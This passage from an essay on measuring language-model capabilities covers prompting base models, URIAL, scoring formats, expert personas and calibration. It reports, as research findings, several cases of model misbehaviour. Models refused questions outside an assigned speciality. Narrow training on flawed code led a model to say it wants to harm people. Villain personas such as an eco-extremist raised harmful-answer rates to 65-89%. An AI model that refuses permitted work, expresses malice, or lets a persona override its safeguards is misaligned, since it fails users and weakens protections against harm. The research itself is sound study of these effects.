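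The way Curie failed supports this. With the original prompt and no examples, it often didn't attempt a translation, and instead wrote more French or a row of underscores, as if for a pupil to fill in. An average score doesn't distinguish bad translations from missing ones. If Curie scored 33.3 whenever it tried and zero otherwise, it would average 18.7 by trying about 56% of the time. This estimate is rough because BLEU isn't a simple average over sentences. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) describes a follow-up experiment that seemed to confirm that the original prompt mainly reduced the number of attempts.

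Later evidence suggests that location isn't the whole story. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, gave base models examples of questions with answers, then scored their replies to new requests on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B with six examples:

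| Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25 |
| Answers without their questions | 6.98 |
| Questions with correct answers | 7.81 |
| Questions with answers to other questions of the same type | 5.49 |
| Questions with each answer moved along by one | 2.13 |

The model's replies depended heavily on how the answers in the examples related to the questions. If the examples had only signalled "answer the user's question", mixing up the answers should have done little harm. Task location could still explain the result if the mixed-up examples located a different task, that of giving irrelevant replies. Zhao and colleagues also note that in earlier work random labels barely hurt performance on classification, so the effect varies by task.

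The number of examples is probably better evidence. Once a model has located a task, more examples should add nothing, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests the benefit did level off after 10 to 30. But they point to other research in which summarisation, classification and translation clearly benefit from many more. It is hard to explain those gains without some learning from the prompt. Both effects seem real, then, and the first few examples do most of the locating. (Few-shot prompts later became less useful for models trained to reason.)

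### Borrowing a situation

When behaviour is easier to imply than to describe, Reynolds and McDonell suggest choosing a familiar situation that already contains it. Suppose a user wants GPT-3 to explain things thoroughly and simply and to point out mistakes. If the user states these wishes in the prompt, GPT-3 might write a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps telling the other that they are wrong. Presenting the exchange as a lesson between a teacher and a student implies all three wishes and makes the text more likely to stay consistent.

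Describing a situation in a prompt also brings in other things the model associates with it. In one prompt, a narrator puts a question to an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer. For a question about making advanced AI safe, GPT-3 chose Elon Musk, then had the narrator admit to expecting a philosopher or a computer scientist.

The same approach can get a model to write out its steps. If the answer has to come in the first token, the model must reach it in a single pass of computation. Reynolds and McDonell therefore added lines such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" to their prompts. This doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In their own example, with $f(x) = x \times x$, GPT-3 correctly worked out that $f(3) = 9$, but then gave $f(f(3))$ as 27 instead of 81.

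They demonstrate these techniques without reporting scores. The only narrative prompt they measured was the masterful translator prompt, which did slightly worse than the bare labels on Curie and 3 points better on Babbage.

### Three examples that make an assistant

When given a plain request, base models tend to repeat the question, invent more questions, add background or answer badly. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, corrected much of this with a fixed 1,011-token prompt called URIAL. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three requests with sample answers. Two of the answers engage with the question in a friendly way, work through a numbered list and end with a summary. The third request is for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer explains the ethical problem and suggests something better.

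They tested this on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 graded the answers to ordinary requests, and ChatGPT graded the answers to harmful ones for safety, both on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Lin and colleagues got the idea from comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version one token at a time. At each point in the chat model's answers, they gave the base model the text so far and checked its prediction for the next token. Its top prediction matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and that token was among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in words of style and caution, such as "However", and were largest near the start of an answer. Wang and colleagues later found that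 a couple of tokens there can determine the rest of the answer. But this comparison makes the base model look better than it is, because at every step it continues text that the chat model wrote. Left to write the whole answer, it might have strayed after the first few words.

URIAL did worse on MT-Bench, where Zhao and colleagues scored Llama-3-70B at 6.40 with URIAL and its official tuned version at 8.74. For GPT-4, the scores were 6.50 and 8.99. Much of the loss came in the second round of each conversation, probably because all three URIAL examples end after one reply. When the researchers extended the examples to two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's second-round score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. In the first round, URIAL matched or beat the tuned version for only two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. The description of the assistant made little difference, so URIAL's effect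 came mostly from the examples.

Lin and colleagues argued that their results support the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which says that post-training mainly teaches a style for knowledge the base model already has. Later work is more sceptical. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tests URIAL alongside a method for isolating the superficial part of post-training. It finds that superficial changes are enough for safe replies but fall short on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, calls the hypothesis wrong, though it agrees that the base model determines most of the final model's potential. URIAL is good evidence that a short prompt can make a base model write like an assistant, but much weaker evidence of how well prompting works for mathematics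 or long conversations.

### Sampling settings

Some of URIAL's success also came from the way the software chose tokens. The main setting is temperature, $\tau$, which sharpens or flattens the model's distribution before each draw:

$$p_\tau(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/\tau}}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token. A related setting, top-p, draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a share $p$ of the probability.

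An unlikely token can make the rest of an answer worse because the model continues from it. If each token had a 1% chance of making the answer go wrong, a 300-token answer would go wrong about 95% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.2, a base model, scored 6.61 on the first round of MT-Bench without any examples, as long as the temperature was 0 and the software penalised repetition. Adding URIAL's examples raised the score only to 7.00. The base model's score depended heavily on temperature without examples, but was stable at nearly every setting with them. The tuned version was stable at every setting. So a tester who runs a base model and a chat model at a temperature of 1 will probably underestimate the base model, even though using the same setting for both looks fair.

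### Scoring the text or asking for a letter

Multiple-choice tests are the most common way to measure base models, and there are two ways to run them. If a question asks for the main material of the Earth's core and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, the tester can list the options with letters and check which letter the model gives the highest probability. The tester can also leave out the list, put each option after "Answer:" in turn, and compare the probabilities of the option texts. The second method is closer to what a base model does in training.

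Scoring the text needs a correction, because longer options are less probable simply for being longer. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a standard for such tests, compare several. One divides the log-probability of option $a$ by its number of characters. Another compares its probability after question $q$ with its probability after the word "Answer:" alone:

$$\text{score}(a) = \ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{“Answer:”})}$$

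This helps when the correct option is an unusual phrase. "Whirlpool bath" is less common than "Bathtub" whatever the question is.

Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models both ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models were close to chance when they had to choose a letter, but above it when the researchers scored the text of each answer. For the strongest, Llama3-70B, the letter method gave 93.7% and the text method 69.0%. They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through pre-training. On MMLU, its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its text score was already rising. At that point the model learned to use the letter format, which someone looking only at letter scores would have mistaken for a sudden gain in knowledge.

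Published scores often don't show which method was used. Gu and colleagues list three sources that put Mistral-7B between 54.9% and 60.0% on ARC-Challenge, but the model scores 78.6% when it answers by letter after five examples. Their standard therefore runs both methods and keeps the better result. Taking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate performance slightly, but this bias is small compared with gaps of 20 points.

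*OPEN-1B* (2026), a documented training run for a small model, still follows this rule except on MMLU, which it tests only by letter to save computing. Its comparison model, OLMo 2 1B, scores 26.9% on that test, where guessing would give 25%. Gu and colleagues got 31.1% by text from Pythia-1B, which is older and weaker overall, so the 26.9% probably reflects difficulty with answering by letter more than a lack of knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using a separate, easier set of tests for small models.

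The better format also depends on the task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 base and tuned models with no examples. On ARC-Easy, the models averaged 89.1% by letter and 62.6% by text. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible ending for a passage, they averaged 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by text. A "which of the following" question makes little sense without the list, whereas finishing a passage is what models are trained to do in pre-training.

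A single example can close much of the gap between the letter and text scores. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, one example raised the letter score of the base model Llama-3.2-3B from 54% to 70%, and a second raised it to 74%. Its text score was 78%. One example can't teach much about the physical world, so this looks like task location. But examples can also lower the letter score. Llama-3.2-1B's letter score on ARC-Easy fell from 67% with no examples to 50% with one and 38% with ten, while its text score rose from 55% to 70%.

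The format can reverse a conclusion. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how compressing a small model affects its ability to tell a correct answer from a made-up one. After compression, accuracy rose by 9.8 points when the test scored the text of the answers and fell by 13.6 points when it asked for a letter, with the same model and questions. The model was instruction-tuned, so this isn't only a problem for base models.

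### Can a failed prompt show that an ability is missing?

On 17 July 2020 the writer Gwern reminded GPT-3 users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 seemed to fail. Curie's translations and the letter scores on HellaSwag are apparent failures of this kind.

nostalgebraist gives a reason to expect them. GPT-3 learned to predict text by people who were often ignorant or wrong, and predicting such text well means making the mistakes its writer would make. A wrong answer may be a good prediction of a bad writer.

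The maxim is logically sound because, as with the school problem, a genuine success shows that the model has the ability, while a failure doesn't show that it lacks it. But then nobody could ever show that a model lacks any ability, because there is always another prompt to try. Claims of ability also become too easy to satisfy, since a prompt that contains the answer works too. nostalgebraist argues that even in an honest search for prompts, the person searching contributes knowledge of the language and the task, so the result measures the human and the model together. And if testers search harder for prompts that suit the newest model, they will overestimate its lead over smaller ones.

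A test by the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) shows how a model's failures can be evidence. A LessWrong user called rictic had reported that GPT-3 could often tell sensible questions from nonsense if instructed in the prompt to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added a third reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and gave an example of each reply. He then tested GPT-3 on about 25 questions and published them all.

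When Davis asked GPT-3 whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, it produced "yo be real", which is odd but meaningful. When he asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad, it produced "I don't know". Of the seven answers it did give, five were right and two were wrong. Davis concluded that it did better than chance but was unreliable, and stressed that the sample was small.

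A defender of the maxim could blame Davis's prompt, which offers "I don't know" as an easy way out. Davis partly checked this by running some of the questions with rictic's original wording. The "yo be real" replies stayed the same, and the questions that had got "I don't know" now got wrong answers. A better prompt might still exist, but rictic's claim was about what GPT-3 does with a particular prompt, and new questions can refute that claim. The test also exposes a weakness in the maxim's first half. The original successes were real, but they didn't prove that GPT-3 had the ability people read into them, because a cruder ability would have produced many of the same replies.

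nostalgebraist's own solution is to train the model on the task, which removes any doubt about what the tester wants. He compares this with putting food at the end of a maze before judging whether a mouse can find its way. BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well after such training as GPT-3 did with examples in its prompt. Either the prompts were hiding much of GPT-3's ability, or the extra size had added very little. Failure after training is much stronger evidence than failure after prompting, though success may mean that the training taught the skill. nostalgebraist doubts that this matters much, since adjusting only a small part of a model's weights works nearly as well as adjusting all of them. (The essay is an unfinished draft that its author no longer fully endorses, and its forecast that larger models would gain no new kinds of intelligence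 has aged badly. The argument about measurement doesn't depend on that forecast.)

Repeated failures can also be evidence, though not proof, that a model lacks an ability. Suppose each new prompt would bring out the ability with probability $q$ if the model had it. A model with the ability would then fail $n$ prompts in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.3$ and ten prompts, that is about 3%, so a tester who began undecided should become fairly confident that the ability is missing.

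The calculation assumes that the prompts fail independently, but one person's prompts usually have a lot in common. OpenAI researchers had asked models of different sizes about US presidents in a question-and-answer format, and concluded that the small ones could only answer "George Washington" for every president. nostalgebraist instead gave small GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at the models' predictions for each next name. The right name was often among the top ten. That is weak evidence that the models had learned the order, since a model that had only learned the names of famous presidents would sometimes manage it too. But it shows more knowledge than answering "George Washington" every time, and ten rewordings of the original question might all have failed to reveal that knowledge.

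## Does telling a chat model who it is make it more capable?

Giving a base model a role in the prompt, as in Mayne's "professor trick", makes it more likely to write as a knowledgeable author would. Post-training has already determined who speaks in a chat model's answers, so it is less obvious what "You are a chemistry professor" adds. Developers still write such lines constantly. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts (the instructions a developer places before a conversation), more than 90% of which gave the model a role or identity.

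### One character among many

The theory that best explains why a role might matter comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the fact that a base model learns to predict speeches, stories and forum threads. To do this well, it has to represent the people who wrote them or appear in them, including what they know and want. Post-training then selects one such character, the Assistant, and refines its traits, and in a chat the model writes that character's lines.

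Some of the evidence comes from narrow training with broad effects. Training a model to put security flaws in code that users requested in good faith can lead it to say, in unrelated conversations, that it wants to harm people. This doesn't happen when the training requests explicitly ask for flawed code, even though the code is the same. That makes sense if training works as evidence about the Assistant's character, since writing flawed code on request doesn't suggest malice.

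The Assistant also depends on the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation markers, it treated them as a line in a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file, much as Ministral continued a homework-help page.

Another of their results fits the theory less well. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless task and a request to help poison a water supply. The model gave the harmless task's side of the coin as the result 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The base model showed no such preference across many versions of this test. So post-training can affect text outside the Assistant's lines, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers.

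The theory predicts that giving the model the role of a less able character will lower its performance, because it will write that character's mistakes. It also predicts that a more able character can help only if the Assistant performs below what the model can do. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. Choosing a different character fixes the mistake only in the first case.

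### How far a role moves the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured where the Assistant lies among other characters. They instructed three open chat models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions under each of five prompts per role. While a model answered, they recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Averaging these over the answers that fitted a role gave one vector for that role. The Assistant Axis is then the difference between two averages:

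$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The first term comes from answers given without a special role, and the second is the mean of the role vectors. This direction largely matches the one along which the roles differ most. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie near the Assistant's end, while ghosts, bards and hermits lie towards the other. When the researchers ran the same text through the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, the main directions were nearly identical to those in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have placed the Assistant among characters that the base model already represented.

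This is a reason to expect little from expert roles. Researcher, lawyer and debugger are all close to the default, and models given these roles typically still described themselves as AI models. The prompt "You are a mathematician" describes a speaker much like the one post-training already provides, while a toddler is presumably much further from it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds that role-play may partly use the same internal machinery that separates the Assistant from story text. If so, a distant role moves the model some way towards writing fiction, where a wrong answer can be what the character would say.

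Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. In conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user, the models stayed near the Assistant when discussing coding or writing but moved away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, so what the user types later can move the model away from a role set at the start.

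Roles also fade over a conversation. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues gave two small models an occupation in the system prompt and found that they expressed it less and less over 30 turns. Also adding the role directly to the models' activations made it stronger at first but didn't slow the decline. The Assistant role may be less stable in coding than Lu and colleagues' short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. A single reminder largely restored the intended tone.

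### Expert roles and correct answers

Savir Basil and colleagues at the Wharton business school tested whether giving a model a role affects its accuracy. According to the school's publication, Knowledge at Wharton, they gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another, covering science, engineering and law. Some prompts described the model as an expert in the question's subject, and others as a different kind of expert, a layperson or a child. A baseline prompt gave no role.

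Expert roles usually did not raise accuracy above the baseline, and using a physics expert for physics questions made little difference. The few gains were small and limited to particular models. The "toddler" role lowered accuracy in four of the six models, and the wrong kind of expert sometimes lowered it too. Some models declined to answer questions outside their assigned speciality, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

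This is roughly the asymmetry that the persona selection model predicts. If models ignored roles, the toddler role would not have hurt performance. The refusals are a particularly clear case of under-elicitation, since a model that declines a physics question because it is supposed to be a lawyer still has the same knowledge of physics.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that even expert roles can reduce accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the role makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but this is only a possible explanation. The drop might instead come from the added text itself, and a comparison with irrelevant text of the same length would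 help to test this.

Hu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which expert roles improved reasoning, and one that tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit. Some of the gains may have little to do with expertise. Hu and colleagues also tested two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On MT-Bench, the conversation test graded by another model, every role raised these models' grades for reasoning, coding and science, and an expert in the matching field did no better than a random one. The researchers think that any long, structured context triggers the reasoning these models learned in training, much as "Okay" did for Olmo-3-7B.

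*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to expert roles, reporting that one suited to the task is often the best of those tried. But the advantage can disappear in a strong model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.8% as a mathematical expert and 72.6% as either a high-school student or a master carpenter. Repeated runs with the same role typically varied by about a point, so these differences are within the noise.

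### What roles do change

Roles have clearer effects on the many requests that have no single correct answer. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. The last column shows the results when software chose the most suitable of 38 detailed roles for each question.

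| Grade | No role | General expert | Chosen role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of six grades | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

Roles made the answers deeper but less clear, and these effects nearly cancelled out in the average. The chosen role raised the score very slightly when people wanted advice, for example about chest pain (4.40 against 4.38), and lowered it more when they wanted a concept explained (4.32 against 4.44). That row is weaker evidence than the Wharton tests because a model graded accuracy without an answer key.

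Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real conversations where users had assigned the model a role, and made a second version of each task without the role. They added the same constraints to both versions, such as writing exactly eight sentences or using no commas, and used a program to check whether the model had obeyed them. A judge model graded the rest. The table shows how the role changed scores for five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

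| Model | Expert depth | Completeness of procedure | Constraints obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

In one of these tasks, a user wanted Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The model described a generic prediction system when it was given no role. When the prompt included "as a data scientist", the model dealt with the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that the usual fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. Its grade for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

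This apparent gain in ability came from a change in the kind of answer the model gave, since its knowledge was the same with or without the role. A plain request for specialist detail might have worked just as well, but neither Ji and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues tested one. It is also unclear whether roles made the answers more accurate. Judge models from other companies regraded 200 pairs, and their grades confirmed the gains in depth and procedure but conflicted on accuracy. Answers written in a role also contained more unsupported details, such as statistics without a source, mainly because they were more detailed overall.

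The drop in obeyed constraints is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in all eight models and didn't depend on answer length. However, the simulated user replied separately to each version of a conversation, so differences after the first turn aren't purely due to the role. The drop seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who report that expert roles help models follow a requested format, but the two findings rest on different measures. Hu and colleagues used a judge model's overall grade on MT-Bench, where an email with a subject line and a list of questions scores well, rather than a program that counts sentences. Roles seem to help a model produce the kind of document a professional would write, which can conflict with the exact rules a user sets.

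Roles can also strongly affect what a model is willing to do. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of a set of dangerous questions. When the prompt assigned a character likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist, the rate rose to between 65% and 89%. Hu and colleagues' "Safety Monitor" role had the opposite effect, raising refusals on a set of such attacks from 53% to 71%. A role can therefore raise a model's score a great deal without adding any knowledge if refusals are keeping the score down.

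Much less may change when a role has to guide decisions. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) gave models 50 personas and had them set priorities for a board game of world conquest, such as how much to favour attacking the strongest player. A program then used those priorities to choose moves. When the models set the priorities directly, the personas made little difference. In a second version, each model answered a questionnaire in character, with statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions", and fixed rules turned the answers into priorities. Personas that suggested strategic thinking then did better in the game. So the models could work out what a strategist would prefer, but they needed specific questions to turn those preferences into different play.

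### Does reinforcement learning make roles matter less?

Oh and colleagues propose that sensitivity to roles depends on post-training, and that RLVR reduces it. They measure this with a persona stability score. If $a_p$ is a model's accuracy on a test when given role $p$, the score is the worst accuracy divided by the best:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{\min_p a_p}{\max_p a_p}$$

A score of 1 means the role makes no difference, and a score of 0.5 means the model is half as accurate with the worst role as with the best.

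Their theory concerns a version of RLVR in which the training prompts contain roles. Let $\mu$ be the chance that the starting model solves a problem when given a certain role. Training rewards correct answers but also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Correct responses have a reward of 1 and wrong ones a reward of 0, so accuracy after training is

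$$\alpha = \frac{e^{1/\beta}\mu}{e^{1/\beta}\mu + 1 - \mu}$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about 7.39, and the model solves a problem 30% of the time with one role and 60% with another. The first accuracy becomes 2.22 / (2.22 + 0.70), or about 0.76, and the second becomes 4.43 / (4.43 + 0.40), or about 0.92. The stability score rises from 0.50 to about 0.83. As $\beta$ approaches zero, both accuracies and the score approach 1.

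Whether the model became less sensitive to the role depends on how we measure sensitivity. Before training, the weaker role led to 1.75 times as many errors as the stronger one (70% against 40%). Afterwards, it led to about 2.9 times as many (24% against 8%). The odds of a correct answer differ by a factor of 3.5 both before and after, because training multiplies the odds by the same amount for every role. The stability score rises because both accuracies get closer to 100%, and anything else that made a model much more accurate would tend to raise it too.

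The proof also doesn't cover ordinary RLVR, in which the training prompts contain no roles. Oh and colleagues rely on experiments for that case, and first compared released models on MATH-500 using 16 roles. The Qwen3 models scored between 0.88 and 0.97. Llama models, which had no RLVR, scored 0.50 at 1 billion parameters, 0.71 at 8 billion and 0.93 at 70 billion.

This comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the other differences between the families. Size clearly matters within the Llama family. Only the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison was trained with RLVR directly, and the smaller ones learned from the outputs of larger models. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B both solve a little under half of the problems, yet their stability scores are 0.88 and 0.71, so accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference in stability. But the two models also differ in their pre-training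 data.

The stability score can also depend on a single odd role. Llama-3.3-70B does worst in a role that tells it to be "dumb and lazy" and to answer without much effort, so it is arguably following instructions when it does worse. Without that role, its stability rises from 0.93 to 0.97, level with the largest Qwen3 model.

In a second set of experiments, Oh and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same school-level word problems and tested them on the harder problems in MATH-500. For the "with roles" copies, each training prompt included one of 25 roles, such as an airline pilot or a Zen master, none of which appeared in the test.

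| Training | Worst role | Best role | Mean accuracy | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.619 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 0.805 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with roles | 33.0% | 35.3% | 34.2% | 0.880 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.675 |
| RLVR with roles | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.818 |

(The published stability scores are close to the ratio of the worst and best accuracies but don't match it exactly.)

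Ordinary RLVR raised stability only slightly, from 0.619 to 0.675. Supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on written solutions, raised it far more, but mainly by lowering the accuracy of the best role. The most stable model in the table is also the least accurate, so a high stability score is of little use without the accuracies.

Other results count against a special effect of RLVR. Training the same model on solutions written by Llama-3.1-70B, whose developers did not use RLVR, gave a stability of 0.720 and nearly the same mean accuracy as RLVR. On the school-level problems, RLVR left stability almost unchanged (0.956 before and 0.959 after), and on easy coding tasks stability fell from 0.741 to 0.721. These small training runs made a single pass through the problems, so the much longer runs behind commercial models could have a larger effect. But the controlled evidence doesn't support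 the claim that RLVR on its own systematically makes models less sensitive to roles.

The evidence for including roles in the training is better. Compared with ordinary RLVR, including roles raised accuracy with the worst role by 7 points, left the mean about the same, and lowered accuracy with the best role by 1 point. So this training reduces the damage from a bad role, but it doesn't help anyone find a role that makes the model more capable.

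Ignoring a role can also be a fault, as in role-play or a tutoring exercise. In one test, Oh and colleagues told models to be a kindergartener who had just learned numbers, then asked for the distance between two points on a graph. The starting model replied that it didn't understand because "My teacher only taught me numbers 1 to 10." This reply fits the role but earns no credit as a math answer. The model trained on written solutions ignored the role and gave the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$, in plain mathematical prose.

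Oh and colleagues used the PersonaGym test to measure how consistently models stay in character. The starting model scored 3.19. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 2.53 and ordinary RLVR lowered it to 3.06, while RLVR with roles raised it to 3.41. A model can therefore get better at staying in character while its math performance depends less on its role.

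## What does questioning a chat model like an examiner reveal?

In evaluator-style questioning, the tester leaves out the role and asks the model about its answers as well as the problem. This method depends heavily on post-training. A base model that has written "1,251" for the school problem could easily follow "How confident are you?" with another exercise. Instruction tuning uses conversations in which each reply answers the user's latest message, including questions about earlier replies, and RLHF reinforces this behavior.

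The model's own earlier answer is part of the text it continues. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that language models typically have no explicit way to tell words they wrote from words someone else supplied. If a tester put the wrong answer, 556, into a chat model's turn and asked why it took two-thirds of 834, the model might well give a reason for a step it never took. A good justification shows that the model can defend an answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model reached it.

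### One question in several forms

Rewording a question is an easy way to check a chat model without an answer key. If the question has one right answer and two wordings get different answers, at least one of those answers is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the model can give the same wrong answer to both wordings.

When asked whether it knows something, a model can deny knowledge it has or claim knowledge it lacks. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly names lignite as the coal that is brown and fibrous, but says it doesn't know when "Do you know the answer?" comes before the question. In another, it says it doesn't know when asked directly, but gives a detailed wrong answer to the "do you know" version. The examples illustrate a training method that makes models more consistent, so they don't show how common the problem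 is.

A tester can also avoid questions and compare the probabilities a model assigns to possible completions. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using 192 short stories about a moved object. In one, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. If David was out at the time, he should still think it is in the garage. The researchers gave 41 open models the story followed by "David thinks the wine is in the" and compared the probabilities of the two places. For the 21 instruction-tuned models, they also tried a chat format with the question "Where does David think the wine is?"

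The question format averaged 62% and the completion format 59.4%, a small but statistically significant difference. The best models did not gain from the question format, and the highest score, 74.4%, came from the completion format. People scored about 83%.

In the question format, the researchers also supplied the start of the reply ("David thinks the wine is in the") and measured the same two probabilities, so the comparison didn't test free answers. They also added the chat markers and the question together, and either could explain the gain. Still, at least on this task, instruction-tuned models evidently keep most of their ability to give the right answer by completing plain text.

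### What calibration means

Requests for confidence are the best-studied kind of examiner's question, because a tester can check the answers against results. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares two models on US medical licensing questions. On questions where GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at about the same confidence.

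To get a single number, testers sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and ECE stands for expected calibration error. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), then gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

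A low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence useful. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

### Reading confidence from probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They took the probability a model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated, and examples in the prompt improved calibration further. The format also mattered a good deal, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration.

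Models that had been through RLHF looked badly calibrated on the same kind of test, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, that temperature lowers the 97% to about 68%. Because one setting worked for all three, the training had probably exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can undo.

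OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar change in GPT-4, whose probabilities were well calibrated after pre-training and less so after post-training.

Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning reward different things. Suppose a model's best estimate is that answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. In next-token prediction, the model does best by giving A a probability of 70%. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58 on average, while always choosing A earns 0.70. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A still has only a 70% chance of being right.

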